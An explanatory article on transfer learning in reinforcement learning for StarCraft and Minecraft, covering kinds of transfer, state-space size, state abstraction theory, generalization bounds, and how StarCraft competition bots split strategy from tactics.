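# Transfer of learning to real-time strategy and open-world games, where situations rarely repeat

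## What the games ask of a learner and what transfer means

Transfer, in machine learning, is the effect of learning in one setting on performance or learning speed in another. Researchers often study it in video games, where success is easy to measure and a program can play as many times as the computers allow. StarCraft is a real-time strategy game, a genre that *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI* (Robertson and Watson, 2014) describes as simplified military simulation. Minecraft is an open-world game, in which the player roams a large landscape and decides what to do there. Transfer is hard in both games because a player almost never meets the same situation twice, so a program can't succeed by remembering what worked in an identical one. That leaves the questions of what does repeat and whether a program can learn it.

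### A match of StarCraft

Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft in 1998 and later its sequel, StarCraft II. Researchers have used both games, and matches run in much the same way in each. Two players start in different places on a map, each with a main building and a few workers. Each player has picked one of three races, which have their own units and buildings. In *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues describe Protoss units as expensive and strong, Zerg units as cheap and weak, and Terran units as versatile.

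The workers gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas. The player spends these on more workers, buildings, soldiers and war machines, and on research that unlocks stronger ones. More resources lie elsewhere on the map, so growing the economy means building new bases and defending them. The match ends when one player has destroyed all the other's buildings, though players who see that they cannot win often give up first. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), who turned the sequel into a research environment in *StarCraft II*, say a match can last from a few minutes to an hour.

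Minerals spent on a worker can't be spent on a soldier. A player who buys workers early will have a smaller army at first but a bigger one later, and whether that is wise depends on what the opponent is doing. The player usually can't see this, because a "fog of war" covers the map except near the player's own units. The player therefore has to send scouts, and what a scout has seen starts to go out of date once the scout leaves or dies.

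Both players give orders at the same time while the game keeps running, at 24 frames per second in the original StarCraft, and many orders take time to complete. Each player may command up to 200 units. According to Vinyals and colleagues, people make between 30 and 300 actions per minute, roughly rising with skill, and professionals often spike above 500. Even at that speed, a player who is directing a fight is neglecting something at their base.

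StarCraft players make decisions on three scales. Strategy covers long-range choices, such as what to build, when to expand and when to attack. Tactics covers medium-range choices about where to send groups of units and which fights to take. Micromanagement is the second-by-second control of individual units in a fight. A single attack can involve all three. In a "rush", the player decides to build a small army quickly and attack before the opponent is ready (strategy), moves the army to surround the defenders (tactics), and then pulls each wounded unit out of range while the others keep firing (micromanagement).

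Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a strategic choice holds for about three minutes, a tactical one for about thirty seconds and a micromanagement one for about one second. The levels depend on each other. The army that a strategy has produced limits the tactics available, and an unexpected enemy unit in a small fight can justify changing the whole plan. Programmers of StarCraft bots usually split the work into similar levels. Human players divide the game a little differently, into "macro" (keeping up production and expansion) and "micro" (handling units well).

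### A session of Minecraft

Minecraft has no opponent to beat and no required end. Its world is made of blocks of materials such as earth, stone, wood and ore, which the player can dig out and place elsewhere. The software generates the landscape from a number called the seed, so a new seed gives new hills, forests and caves. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019), in their paper on *MineRL*, a collection of recorded human play, write that the game has no single objective and that players set their own subgoals over tens of hours.

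A player typically starts at a random spot with nothing. The player first chops wood from a tree and turns it into planks, sticks and a crafting table, then uses these to make a wooden pickaxe, which can break stone. With the stone, the player can make a better pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, and a furnace, which smelts the ore into iron. An iron pickaxe can mine diamonds, which lie deep underground. Along the way, the player also needs shelter from the monsters that appear after dark, and eventually food.

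Guss and colleagues count 371 distinct items connected by prerequisites of this kind. The game sets no goal, so researchers have to choose one, and for years they usually chose obtaining a diamond. In the version of the task in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021), the program receives a reward the first time it obtains each item on the way, and the attempt ends when the player obtains a diamond or dies, or after 15 minutes.

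In Minecraft, the order in which a player can obtain items is the same in every world. A player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, for example, wherever the iron is. The location of the nearest tree, the shape of the cave and when a monster appears are different each time. Much of the research on Minecraft is about whether a program has learned what stays the same.

### States, policies and rewards

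The state of a game is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next, whether or not the player can see it. In StarCraft the state includes the enemy base under the fog, and in Minecraft it includes the ore behind the cave wall. The player sees only part of the state, called the observation. According to *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), construction in StarCraft II follows fixed build times, but the player must infer most of what the opponent has and does.

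In the standard mathematical model, the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, notes that chess does not quite fit this model, because its rules against repetition depend on earlier positions. A complete state would have to record those positions too.

A policy is the rule by which a program chooses an action from what it observes. A programmer can write one by hand ("if an enemy is in range, shoot"), or the program can learn one. In reinforcement learning, the program learns a policy by acting, receiving rewards and making rewarded actions more likely. In StarCraft the natural reward is the result, which arrives only at the end of the match, perhaps half an hour after the choice that decided it. To provide earlier and more frequent feedback, Vinyals and colleagues also offer Blizzard's running score, which rises as the player mines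 resources and falls as the player loses units and buildings. However, this score correlates only to some extent with winning.

Q-learning, a classic method that Plaat covers, makes it plain why repetition matters. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it adjusts that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

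Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state that followed, $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the program stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each state and action, each step changes one entry, and the change is useful only if the program returns to that state. This works well for noughts and crosses, but in a game with so many states that the program almost never returns to the same one, it will almost never use the entries again.

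Larger games therefore need what Plaat calls function approximation. A neural network takes the state as input and computes the estimate from its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. There are far fewer weights than states, so adjusting them after one state also shifts the estimates for states the program has never visited. This makes it possible to learn without repetition. But if the network treats two states as similar when they call for different actions, experience in one will worsen play in the other.

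A program learning a game with an opponent needs something to play against during training. In self-play, it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. Self-play supplies as many matches as the computers can run, but only the kinds of matches these opponents produce. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that the population of training opponents determines which opponents a program learns to handle. Self-play doesn't apply to collecting a diamond alone in Minecraft, which involves no opponent.

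### Four things called transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least four different changes, and success at one says little about the others.

The smallest change is a new map or level under the same rules. On a new StarCraft map, the mineral fields, ramps and starting positions move, while the units, their costs, the controls and the condition for winning stay the same. The equivalent in Minecraft is a new seed. Procgen, a set of small games with automatically generated levels, was built to test this kind of transfer. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes its standard protocol, in which a program trains on 200 fixed levels and is then tested on the full range of levels the generator can make. A good score shows that the program's policy does not depend on particular layouts, but the test does not measure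 how the policy would perform if a rule changed.

A new mode or task keeps the same game and most of its objects and controls but changes the goal, the opponents or some of the rules. Many Atari 2600 cartridges include such variants. In Freeway the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and a switch sets whether a collision knocks the chicken back one lane or all the way to the kerb. In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. In one variant the ball flies through the bricks instead of bouncing off them, and in another the wall is invisible until the ball hits it. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) uses these variants partly because game designers made them to challenge people, so no researcher could have tuned them to suit a program.

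Minecraft allows a milder change of task. The goal can change from getting a diamond to making a bed or cooking a meal, while the rules of the world stay the same. Playing Zerg after learning Terran in StarCraft is a much bigger change, even though it is still within one game, because nearly every unit and building is new.

A third meaning of transfer is moving from a small game to a larger version of it. Vinyals and colleagues built seven mini-games inside StarCraft II for practicing parts of the full game. In the simplest, a marine, which is a basic soldier, earns a point each time it reaches a beacon. Marines move and respond to orders the same way in the full game. But the full game has a bigger map, many more units and kinds of action, an opponent, and a reward that comes at the end. It also requires new decisions, such as whether to produce a worker or a soldier, which a program can't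 learn by moving a marine to a beacon.

According to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), some transfer methods assume either that both games have the same states and actions or that someone supplies a mapping between them. A network with inputs for three units, for example, has no input for a fourth, so it can't be used unchanged in a game with four.

Finally, the program may face a different game. StarCraft and Minecraft have different rules, goals and graphics, and each key does something different. They may share only the keyboard and mouse and some very general regularities, such as walls blocking movement. Luo and colleagues give the example of gathering a resource. This goal makes sense in many games, but the program still has to recognise the resource in the new game, find out what can be done with it and press the right keys.

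They therefore separate transfer of visual recognition, of control and of reasoning about rules. A program can do well in an unfamiliar game because it steers well, without reasoning about any of the new rules. For the same reason, they warn against assuming that a new map, a new mode and a new game are progressively harder. A new mode can overturn a game's rules, so it may be harder than a different game that shares the original's controls and goals.

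### What exactly carries over

A game-playing program may be called "general" because its makers reused a learning algorithm or because they reused trained weights. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reused the algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, running DreamerV3 with one fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to Minecraft. DreamerV3 learns a separate model and policy for each task, as Luo and colleagues note, so nothing it learns in an Atari game is available in Minecraft.

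Transfer can also mean reusing learned weights. In an example from *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, the program starts the new task with the $Q$ estimates it learned in the old one, and these bias what it tries first. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, describe using knowledge from one game to play another as harder than running the same algorithm on many games.

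When the weights do carry over, the test can allow further practice or forbid it. Zero-shot testing forbids it: Kirk and colleagues exclude any training in the test setting and any data from it. Fine-tuning is further training of the already trained model in the new setting. The general definition in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has room for both. It treats the policy for the new setting as a function of two bodies of information,

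$$\pi = \phi(\mathcal{I}_s, \mathcal{I}_t),$$

where $\mathcal{I}_s$ comes from the earlier, or source, settings and $\mathcal{I}_t$ from the new one, the target. Ordinary learning from scratch is the case where $\mathcal{I}_s$ is empty. In a zero-shot test $\mathcal{I}_t$ is empty, and fine-tuning draws on both.

A program that has learned Freeway in light traffic might be tested in heavy traffic. A team could train a new network on heavy traffic with the same algorithm and settings. A good score would then show that the algorithm can learn both versions, but the experience in light traffic would have played no part in it. The team could instead copy the old weights and run the program without further training. A good score would then show that the old policy already works in heavy traffic.

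If the team copies the weights and then trains further, a good final score is weak evidence of transfer, because the program may have learned the game again. The team has to compare that score with that of a fresh network after the same amount of practice in heavy traffic. Transfer is positive if the copied weights lead to a better score than the fresh network's, and negative if they lead to a worse one. Any claim of transfer has to state the amount of practice. Rusu and colleagues allowed 10 million steps for fine-tuning on each variant, against 200 million for learning one from scratch.

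A network with a bad zero-shot score may still have carried over something useful. It may recognise cars and lanes well but step out at the wrong moment, which a little training could correct. *Transfer of Deep Reactive Policies for MDP Planning* (2018) accordingly lists two indicators of good transfer: a high score before any training on the target, and faster learning there than from scratch.

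## Theory: why exact situations almost never recur

### Counting states

The number of states a game can be in gives a first idea of how often a player will meet the same one twice. Ontañón and colleagues estimate this number for StarCraft by counting only where the units stand. They take a map of 128 by 128 squares, which gives each unit 16,384 possible positions, and 400 units, the most that two players can command between them. If each unit can stand on any square, the number of arrangements is

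$$16{,}384^{400} \approx 10^{1685}.$$

The estimate overcounts by treating a swap of two identical marines as a new state and by including states where units stand inside cliffs or on top of one another. If all 400 units were identical, the estimate would drop to roughly $10^{817}$, because there are about $10^{869}$ ways to order them. Matches often have far fewer than 400 units, but even 50 units give about $10^{211}$ arrangements. The estimate also undercounts, because it leaves out each unit's health, energy and current action, all of which affect what happens next.

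Ontañón and colleagues also estimate how many choices a StarCraft program has in each frame, assuming that it controls 50 to 200 units and that each unit has about ten possible actions. The table compares their figures for StarCraft with the ones they cite for chess and Go.

| Game | Possible states | Choices at each decision | Decisions in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | $10^{50}$ | 35 | 80 |
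| Go | $10^{170}$ | 30 to 300 | 150 to 200 |
| StarCraft | $10^{1685}$ | $10^{50}$ to $10^{200}$ | 36,000 |

The figure of 36,000 decisions counts one for every frame of a 25-minute match. A person who makes 300 actions a minute makes only 7,500 in that time, so people can play well without acting on most frames.

For Minecraft, a similar count can start from the world seed. In the Java edition the seed is a 64-bit number, which allows $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, worlds. If a program had trained in a billion of them, the chance that a new random seed matched one of those would be about one in 18 billion.

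The player's own changes to the world add far more states. If the player can dig out or leave each of the 5,832 blocks in a solid stone cube 18 blocks on each side, there are $2^{5832}$, or about $10^{1755}$, possible patterns, which is more than the StarCraft estimate for a whole map. Real players change fewer blocks, but there are still about $10^{218}$ ways to pick just 100 blocks from the cube, although the player couldn't dig out some of these sets without removing other blocks too.

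Some states do recur. Every StarCraft match on a given map starts from one of a few arrangements, and two matches stay nearly identical while the players give the same opening orders. Once a player in one match sends a worker slightly earlier than in the other, the two matches are unlikely ever to reach the same state again.

### Why a table of values fails

A program that keeps a separate value for each state and action has to try each of them, usually many times. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved how many trials this takes. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a newer proof. For a game with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total number of trials must be at least of the order of

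$$\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error the learner will accept in its values, and $\gamma$ is the number that makes later rewards count for less. The bound holds even if the learner has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state at will. A real player has to get to a state before trying anything there.

Chen and colleagues prove the bound with a family of almost identical games. Every state but one gives a reward for each step the player spends there. Each action has a small chance of sending the player to the remaining state, a dead end with no reward. In the basic game, the same action is slightly safer than the others in every state. Each of the other games has one exception, a state where a different action is safest. To find the exception, the learner has to test every action in every state.

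Testing can be slow even in a two-state version. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance of staying in the rewarding state is 96.3% in one game and 96.7% in the other. After 300 trials, any method still has more than a one in ten chance of misjudging the action's value by more than 0.1 in at least one of these games. With $10^{1685}$ states, a program could not try even one action in each state.

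However, this worst-case bound applies to a learner that must succeed in every possible game of a given size, including games in which no state resembles another. StarCraft is more regular. Whether a wounded marine should retreat rarely depends on the exact position of a worker on the other side of the map, so a program could treat states that differ only in the worker's position as one.

### How abstraction restores repetition

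State abstraction means treating many different states as one because they share the features judged relevant. Suppose a programmer describes each StarCraft state by ten features, such as the size of the player's army and the distance to the nearest enemy, and sorts each feature into four levels. This gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations, often called cells. A program that makes 10 million decisions will visit each cell about ten times on average.

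With 20 features there are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, cells, so the same 10 million decisions could reach at most one cell in 110,000. Even in the smaller table, ten visits to a cell would allow only one try of each action if the program can choose among ten. Real visits also cluster in some cells and miss others.

Some kinds of decision also come up more often than others. If a strategic decision holds for three minutes and a micromanagement decision for one second, as Ontañón and colleagues estimate, a 25-minute match contains about eight strategic decisions and 1,500 micromanagement decisions. Collecting 10 million strategic decisions would take about 1.2 million matches, while collecting as many micromanagement decisions would take fewer than 7,000. This is one reason programmers split the game into levels of decision-making.

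The drawback of abstraction is that it "inherently discards information" (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020, *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*). A Minecraft program with the feature "has a pickaxe" treats a wooden pickaxe and an iron one as the same, even though it should mine diamond ore only with the iron one. The wooden one would destroy the ore and yield nothing.

Merging states can also make a program reject an action that is good in only some of them. Imagine a StarCraft cell that merges two equally common situations. Attacking is worth 1 in the first and −2 in the second, where the enemy has aircraft that the player's units can't hit. Retreating is worth 0 in both. Attacking averages −0.5 across the cell, so the program always retreats and scores 0. If it could tell the two situations apart, it would attack in the first and retreat in the second, scoring 0.5 on average.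 More practice won't help, because the program's estimate of the average is already correct.

### Which states a program can safely merge

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of abstraction, which differ in what two states must share before a program merges them. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states and actions. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the results. It distinguishes planning, where the program knows the merged game's rules and computes a policy, from Q-learning, where it has to learn from experience.

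| Kind | What merged states share | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{model}$ | The reward for each action and the chances of what follows | Yes | Yes |
| $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ | The value of each action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| $\phi_{Q^*}$ | The value of each action if the player then plays perfectly | Yes | Yes |
| $\phi_{a^*}$ | The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the values may never settle unless the program follows a fixed policy while learning |
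| $\phi_{\pi^*}$ | The best action | Not always | Not always |

The last kind can fail even though the states it merges never need different actions. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives an example in which a player moves around a grid. Each state has a column, a row, a colour and a counter. The best action depends only on the column, so $\phi_{\pi^*}$ ignores the rest. But the value of that action also depends on the row, so a program that merges the rows treats good and bad positions as the same and misjudges which moves lead to good ones.

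In the same example, $\phi_{a^*}$ keeps only the column and the row, while $\phi_{Q^*}$ also keeps the colour, because colour changes the $Q^*$ value of an action that the player should never take. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, $\phi_{Q^*}$ reduces the number of states by a factor of 100, and $\phi_{a^*}$ reduces it by a factor of 10,000.

A program can transfer an abstraction from small games to a large one. Walsh and colleagues propose solving several small games, finding which features matter in each, and keeping every feature that mattered in at least one. The program then learns the large game from scratch using only those features. They prefer this to copying the learned values, which depend heavily on the size of the problem. Their guarantees require many small games, and the sample may miss a feature that matters only in a rare kind of game.

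Finding the features is the harder problem. In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) wrote that a human has to supply them in most cases. They proposed finding features in easy settings and using them in hard ones, because finding the structure of a hard problem can take more work than learning to solve it.

Exact definitions also work poorly in games like StarCraft because two states almost never have exactly the same values. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies rules that merge similar states. The resulting policy may not be optimal, but its loss is limited if the merged states are similar enough. A neural network does something comparable when it gives similar values to similar states, but nobody specifies in advance which states it will treat as similar.

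### What limited training hides

Even a program with good features may learn the wrong lesson from a limited number of levels. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. It can learn to read every map perfectly in the zoos where it trains, so reinforcement learning favours the map. But if it misreads the maps of new zoos more than 5% of the time, it would do better there to look through the windows.

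The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has seen too few maps to read every new one correctly, so the otters' location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process, a game in which the player sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge.

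To define it, they consider every game $\mathcal{M}$ that is consistent with the training data $\mathcal{D}$, weighted by how probable it is. At the start of each test episode, chance picks one of these games without telling the program which. If the weights are right, the expected test score of a policy $\pi$ is its average score over these games:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\big].$$

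The policy that does best on average across the games may take actions that are not the best in any one of them, just as looking through windows was never the best choice in a training zoo.

In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, a program had to name the item in a picture. If it guessed wrong, it lost one point and tried the same picture again. A network trained by a form of Q-learning gave the same answer on every try at a picture, because its first answer was right on the training pictures. When that answer was wrong on a new picture, the network repeated it until the episode ended. A version that moved on to its next most likely answer did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

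Suppose the network gives three labels accurate probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Trying the labels from most to least likely loses 0.5 points on average, while repeating the first label for 20 steps loses an average of 8.

Training a Minecraft program on a few seeds similarly rewards memorising those worlds. In each one, the quickest way to get a diamond is to recognise the landscape and dig straight to where the diamond lies. In a new world the program has to search, which was never the quickest option in training.

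Ghosh and colleagues also tried a remedy in which they trained four policies on different, overlapping samples of levels and penalised each for disagreeing with the combined policy. They tested this on four Procgen games with the usual 200 training levels. The method scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of its initial random policy.

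### How similar environments have to be

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, asked how similar environments must be for a program to learn a policy that works across them. An environment here is one game, level or world, and all the environments share the same states and actions. An older result covers the easy case. Suppose that a game lasts $H$ decisions, that the reward for any action differs between two environments by at most $\xi_r$, and that the chances of what follows differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$. Then the total reward of any policy differs by at most

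$$H\,(\xi_r + \xi_{tr}).$$

If the total reward is at most 1 and both differences are much smaller than $1/H$, a policy that is good in one environment is almost as good in the other.

With differences of about $1/H$, the guarantee disappears, and Malik and colleagues proved that learning can become intractable. They made the problem easy in every other way. Each action leads to the same next state in every environment, an efficient algorithm can solve any single environment, and one policy is the best in all of them from the starting state. They call this kind of similarity Weak Proximity. Yet in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of trials of the order of

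$$\min\{A^{H},\,2^{d}\}$$

to find a policy that does well on average, where $d$ is the number of values that describe each state and action.

The proof uses a tree of decisions with a reward that depends on the path. Finding a good path in any one environment is easy, but that path may fail in the others. The small differences in reward hide the path that works in all of them, so the learner has to check the paths one at a time. With two actions and 50 decisions, there are about $10^{15}$ paths.

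Strong Proximity requires one policy to be close to the best from every state, not only from the start as in Weak Proximity. Under this condition, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that settles one decision at a time by trying each action in many environments and keeping the one with the best average prospects. The number of trials no longer grows exponentially with the length of the game. But their proof requires that each action always leads to the same next state in every environment, which is false for StarCraft maps and Minecraft worlds.

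They suggest that their result might still apply if someone supplied a mapping from different environments to a common set of states. Their example is a self-driving car that receives the meaning of a road sign instead of its image. In Minecraft, the mapping might reduce different landscapes to the same state, such as "tree nearby, no pickaxe yet". Such mappings are rarely available, and the same proof implies that learning one can be exponentially hard in the worst case.

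*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can be impossible to play almost perfectly in each new environment without practice there, because two environments may look alike at first and require opposite actions. In some cases, any policy falls short of perfect play by at least half the total possible reward, on average. A StarCraft player who hasn't yet scouted the opponent has a similar problem, since the same view may precede an early attack or a peaceful expansion.

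The other goal is to find the single policy with the best average score across environments. Ye and colleagues show that a program can get close to this after training in a limited number of environments. That number depends on how rich the set of possible policies is.

The same paper also shows that earlier training can greatly reduce the reward a program loses during a fixed amount of practice in a new environment, to a level that doesn't depend directly on the number of states and actions. The benefit shrinks in the long run. In some cases, even a program that knows exactly how likely each environment is can reduce its total loss by no more than a constant factor.

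More recent theory covers programs that learn from a fixed set of recordings, such as replays of past matches. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents two algorithms that provably find a good policy for unseen environments, but only if the program knows which environment each recording came from. The proofs also assume that the training and test environments are drawn independently from the same source. A new Minecraft seed may meet this condition, but a new game does not.

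### Why Go was different

A huge number of possible states does not by itself make a game impossible to learn. Go has about $10^{170}$, so most positions after the opening are new. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, which could cover at most about one in $10^{163}$ of those states. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs.

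AlphaZero did not need positions to repeat, because its neural network could estimate the value of new ones. Go also has some exact repetition, because its rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. A single position can therefore stand for as many as eight, with no loss of information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used this symmetry.

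AlphaZero could also check its estimates by searching ahead. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the program knew the rules perfectly and used them to simulate sequences of moves and score any game that reached its end. If the network misjudged an unfamiliar position, the search could often reveal the mistake before the program moved.

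Search of this kind doesn't require familiar states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a program with a simulator can choose a nearly optimal action by sampling a small part of the tree of possible futures. The computation doesn't grow with the number of states, but it grows exponentially with how far ahead the program looks. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, and a program can stop searching early and use the network's estimate. In StarCraft, looking 200 frames ahead covers only about eight seconds of play.

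Researchers also lack an exact simulator of StarCraft. Robertson and Watson explain that the original game's code is closed, so outsiders don't know its precise rules, and that a program can't set the game to a chosen state or skip the uneventful parts. Churchill, Saffidine and Buro built SparCraft, an approximate simulator of fights. Their search program had five milliseconds per frame and could handle at most eight units on each side. It beat the game's built-in player every time in the simulator but in only 84% of fights in StarCraft itself, partly because SparCraft left out collisions between units and the time they take to accelerate.

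Go is also easier to search than StarCraft because the board shows the whole state. A StarCraft program would have to guess what lies under the fog of war and search from many guesses. Go players take turns, so the program can consider each reply to a known move. In StarCraft, the opponent may be giving an order at the same moment, and the game advances every 42 milliseconds. A Minecraft player usually has no opponent to predict, but much of the world is out of sight. A program without an exact copy of the game would have to learn an approximate model, as DreamerV3 does.

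AlphaZero did not transfer learned skill between games. Plaat points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well, even though the same algorithm learned both games. Go does show that a program can play superbly in positions it has never seen, provided it has trained on that game.

### What counting can prove

A large number of states rules out a table with one entry per state, but it doesn't prove that a game is hard. Adding 399 harmlessly wandering units to the StarCraft II mini-game in which a marine walks to a beacon would create about $10^{1685}$ arrangements, by the same count as before, but "walk towards the beacon" would still work in all of them. The number of states also doesn't rank games by difficulty. Ontañón and colleagues put two-player no-limit poker at about $10^{80}$ states, far fewer than Go, but its players have to cope with hidden cards, a difficulty that Go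 doesn't have.

A more useful number is how many different things the candidate policies might do. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) considers a learner that uses a simulator to find a policy nearly as good as the best in a given set. The number of samples it needs depends on the set's "spanning capacity", roughly how many combinations of state and action the policies could together reach at any one step, rather than on the total number of states.

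For example, a learner with ten fixed StarCraft scripts could play each one many times and keep the one that wins most often, however large the map. But the best of the ten may still be weak. A larger set is more likely to contain a strong script, though finding it generally takes more matches.

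## StarCraft bots in competition: how they separate strategy from tactics

Most StarCraft bots, programs that play the game, pick one of a few prepared strategies and leave the details to other parts of their code. Bots have competed in yearly contests since 2010. They connect to the original StarCraft through BWAPI, a library that lets a program read the game's data and give orders directly. AIIDE, an academic conference on AI in digital entertainment, hosts the longest-running contest.

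*StarCraft Bots and Competitions*, by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues, describes two ways programmers divide up the game, and most bots use both. In "abstraction", one module, or part of the program, sets a goal and another works out how to reach it. In "divide-and-conquer", modules with separate jobs, such as mining and scouting, work side by side.

### A match with UAlbertaBot

A team at the University of Alberta began developing UAlbertaBot in 2010, and the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition still offers the bot's code to newcomers as a starting point. The version that competed in 2012 and 2013 played only Protoss and is simple enough to follow through a match.

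At the start, the Strategy Manager chooses one of three openings, each an early attack with a different unit: the zealot, a cheap fighter that has to get close to its target; the dragoon, which shoots from a distance; or the dark templar, which most enemy units can't see. The Strategy Manager then sends the Production Manager a goal, such as a certain number of zealots.

The Production Manager turns this goal into a build order, the sequence in which the player makes workers, buildings and soldiers. Zealots come from a building called a gateway, which needs a nearby pylon to power it. The bot searches possible sequences, with more or fewer early workers, for one that reaches the goal as early as possible. The search is manageable because costs and building times never change and the search can ignore the opponent.

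When the next item is a building, the Production Manager passes it to the Building Manager. That module gets a location from the Building Placer and a builder from the Worker Manager, which keeps the other workers mining.

Early in the match, the Scout Manager sends one worker to look for the enemy base. The Information Manager records what the scout sees, storing the type and last known position of each enemy unit. Other modules can read these records, so the bot can account for enemies that have disappeared into the fog of war.

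The Game Commander assigns each unit to one manager, so that a worker doesn't receive conflicting orders to mine and scout. It assigns soldiers to the combat module, which groups them into squads and gives each squad a task, such as attacking the enemy base or defending the bot's own.

The bot then has to decide whether the squad should fight. In 2011, according to Churchill in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, it waited until it had a set number of zealots and then kept sending them at the enemy base without ever retreating. Later versions use SparCraft, the approximate combat simulator. The bot gives SparCraft the squad's units and the known enemy units nearby, and SparCraft simulates the fight and predicts the winner. The squad attacks if it is predicted to win and otherwise retreats towards its base.

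Suppose six zealots meet four enemy zealots. The simulation predicts a win, so the squad attacks. If three enemy dragoons then come into view, the next simulation may predict a loss, and the squad will retreat. But the simulation leaves out dragoons that are hidden by the fog of war and haven't been scouted, so the squad may attack when it can't win.

The squad's orders finally reach the micro managers, each of which handles one kind of fighter. They choose a target for each unit and send the commands to the game. A dragoon, for example, can shoot, step back while its weapon reloads, and shoot again, which players call kiting.

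At this level, similar problems recur. For example, a dragoon is often reloading while a zealot approaches, even though the rest of the state is new each time. A programmer has picked out the few features that matter and written a rule for them, so UAlbertaBot handles the situation without learning how.

StarCraft bots pass information from strategy to tactics more easily than from tactics back to strategy. When a bot predicts that a squad will lose a fight, it pulls the squad back but doesn't reconsider its opening. After a 2012 competition, Churchill and colleagues found that most bots were not very good at adapting their strategy to the opponent during a match.

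### Other chains of command

SPAR, another bot in the same comparison, relies on abstraction alone. Its orders pass through four layers. The top layer chooses a strategy, the next breaks it into abstract actions, and the lowest two carry these out and react to events. Only these two can send commands to the game. Three further modules analyse the situation to inform these decisions, for example by trying to recognise the opponent's plan.

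Nova has layers for combat but not for most of its economy. The modules that run its workers, production and construction send commands directly to the game. They coordinate through a "blackboard", a shared store of information, where the Strategy Manager posts its plan for the others to follow.

BroodwarBotQ also lets its economic modules act independently, so two of them may request the same unit. An arbitrator settles this with an auction, where each group bids based on how useful the unit would be and how important the task is. Suppose a worker's usefulness is 0.9 to the builders and 0.6 to the scouts, and the importance of their tasks is 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. If each bid is the product of the two numbers, the builders bid 0.45 and the scouts 0.54, so the worker goes scouting.

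Modules also compete for minerals. In the bot BTHAI, the first module to request them gets them, even if another has a more urgent use. AIUR, by Florian Richoux, avoids this with a Spend Manager that calculates what the bot can afford and sends build instructions to the other managers.

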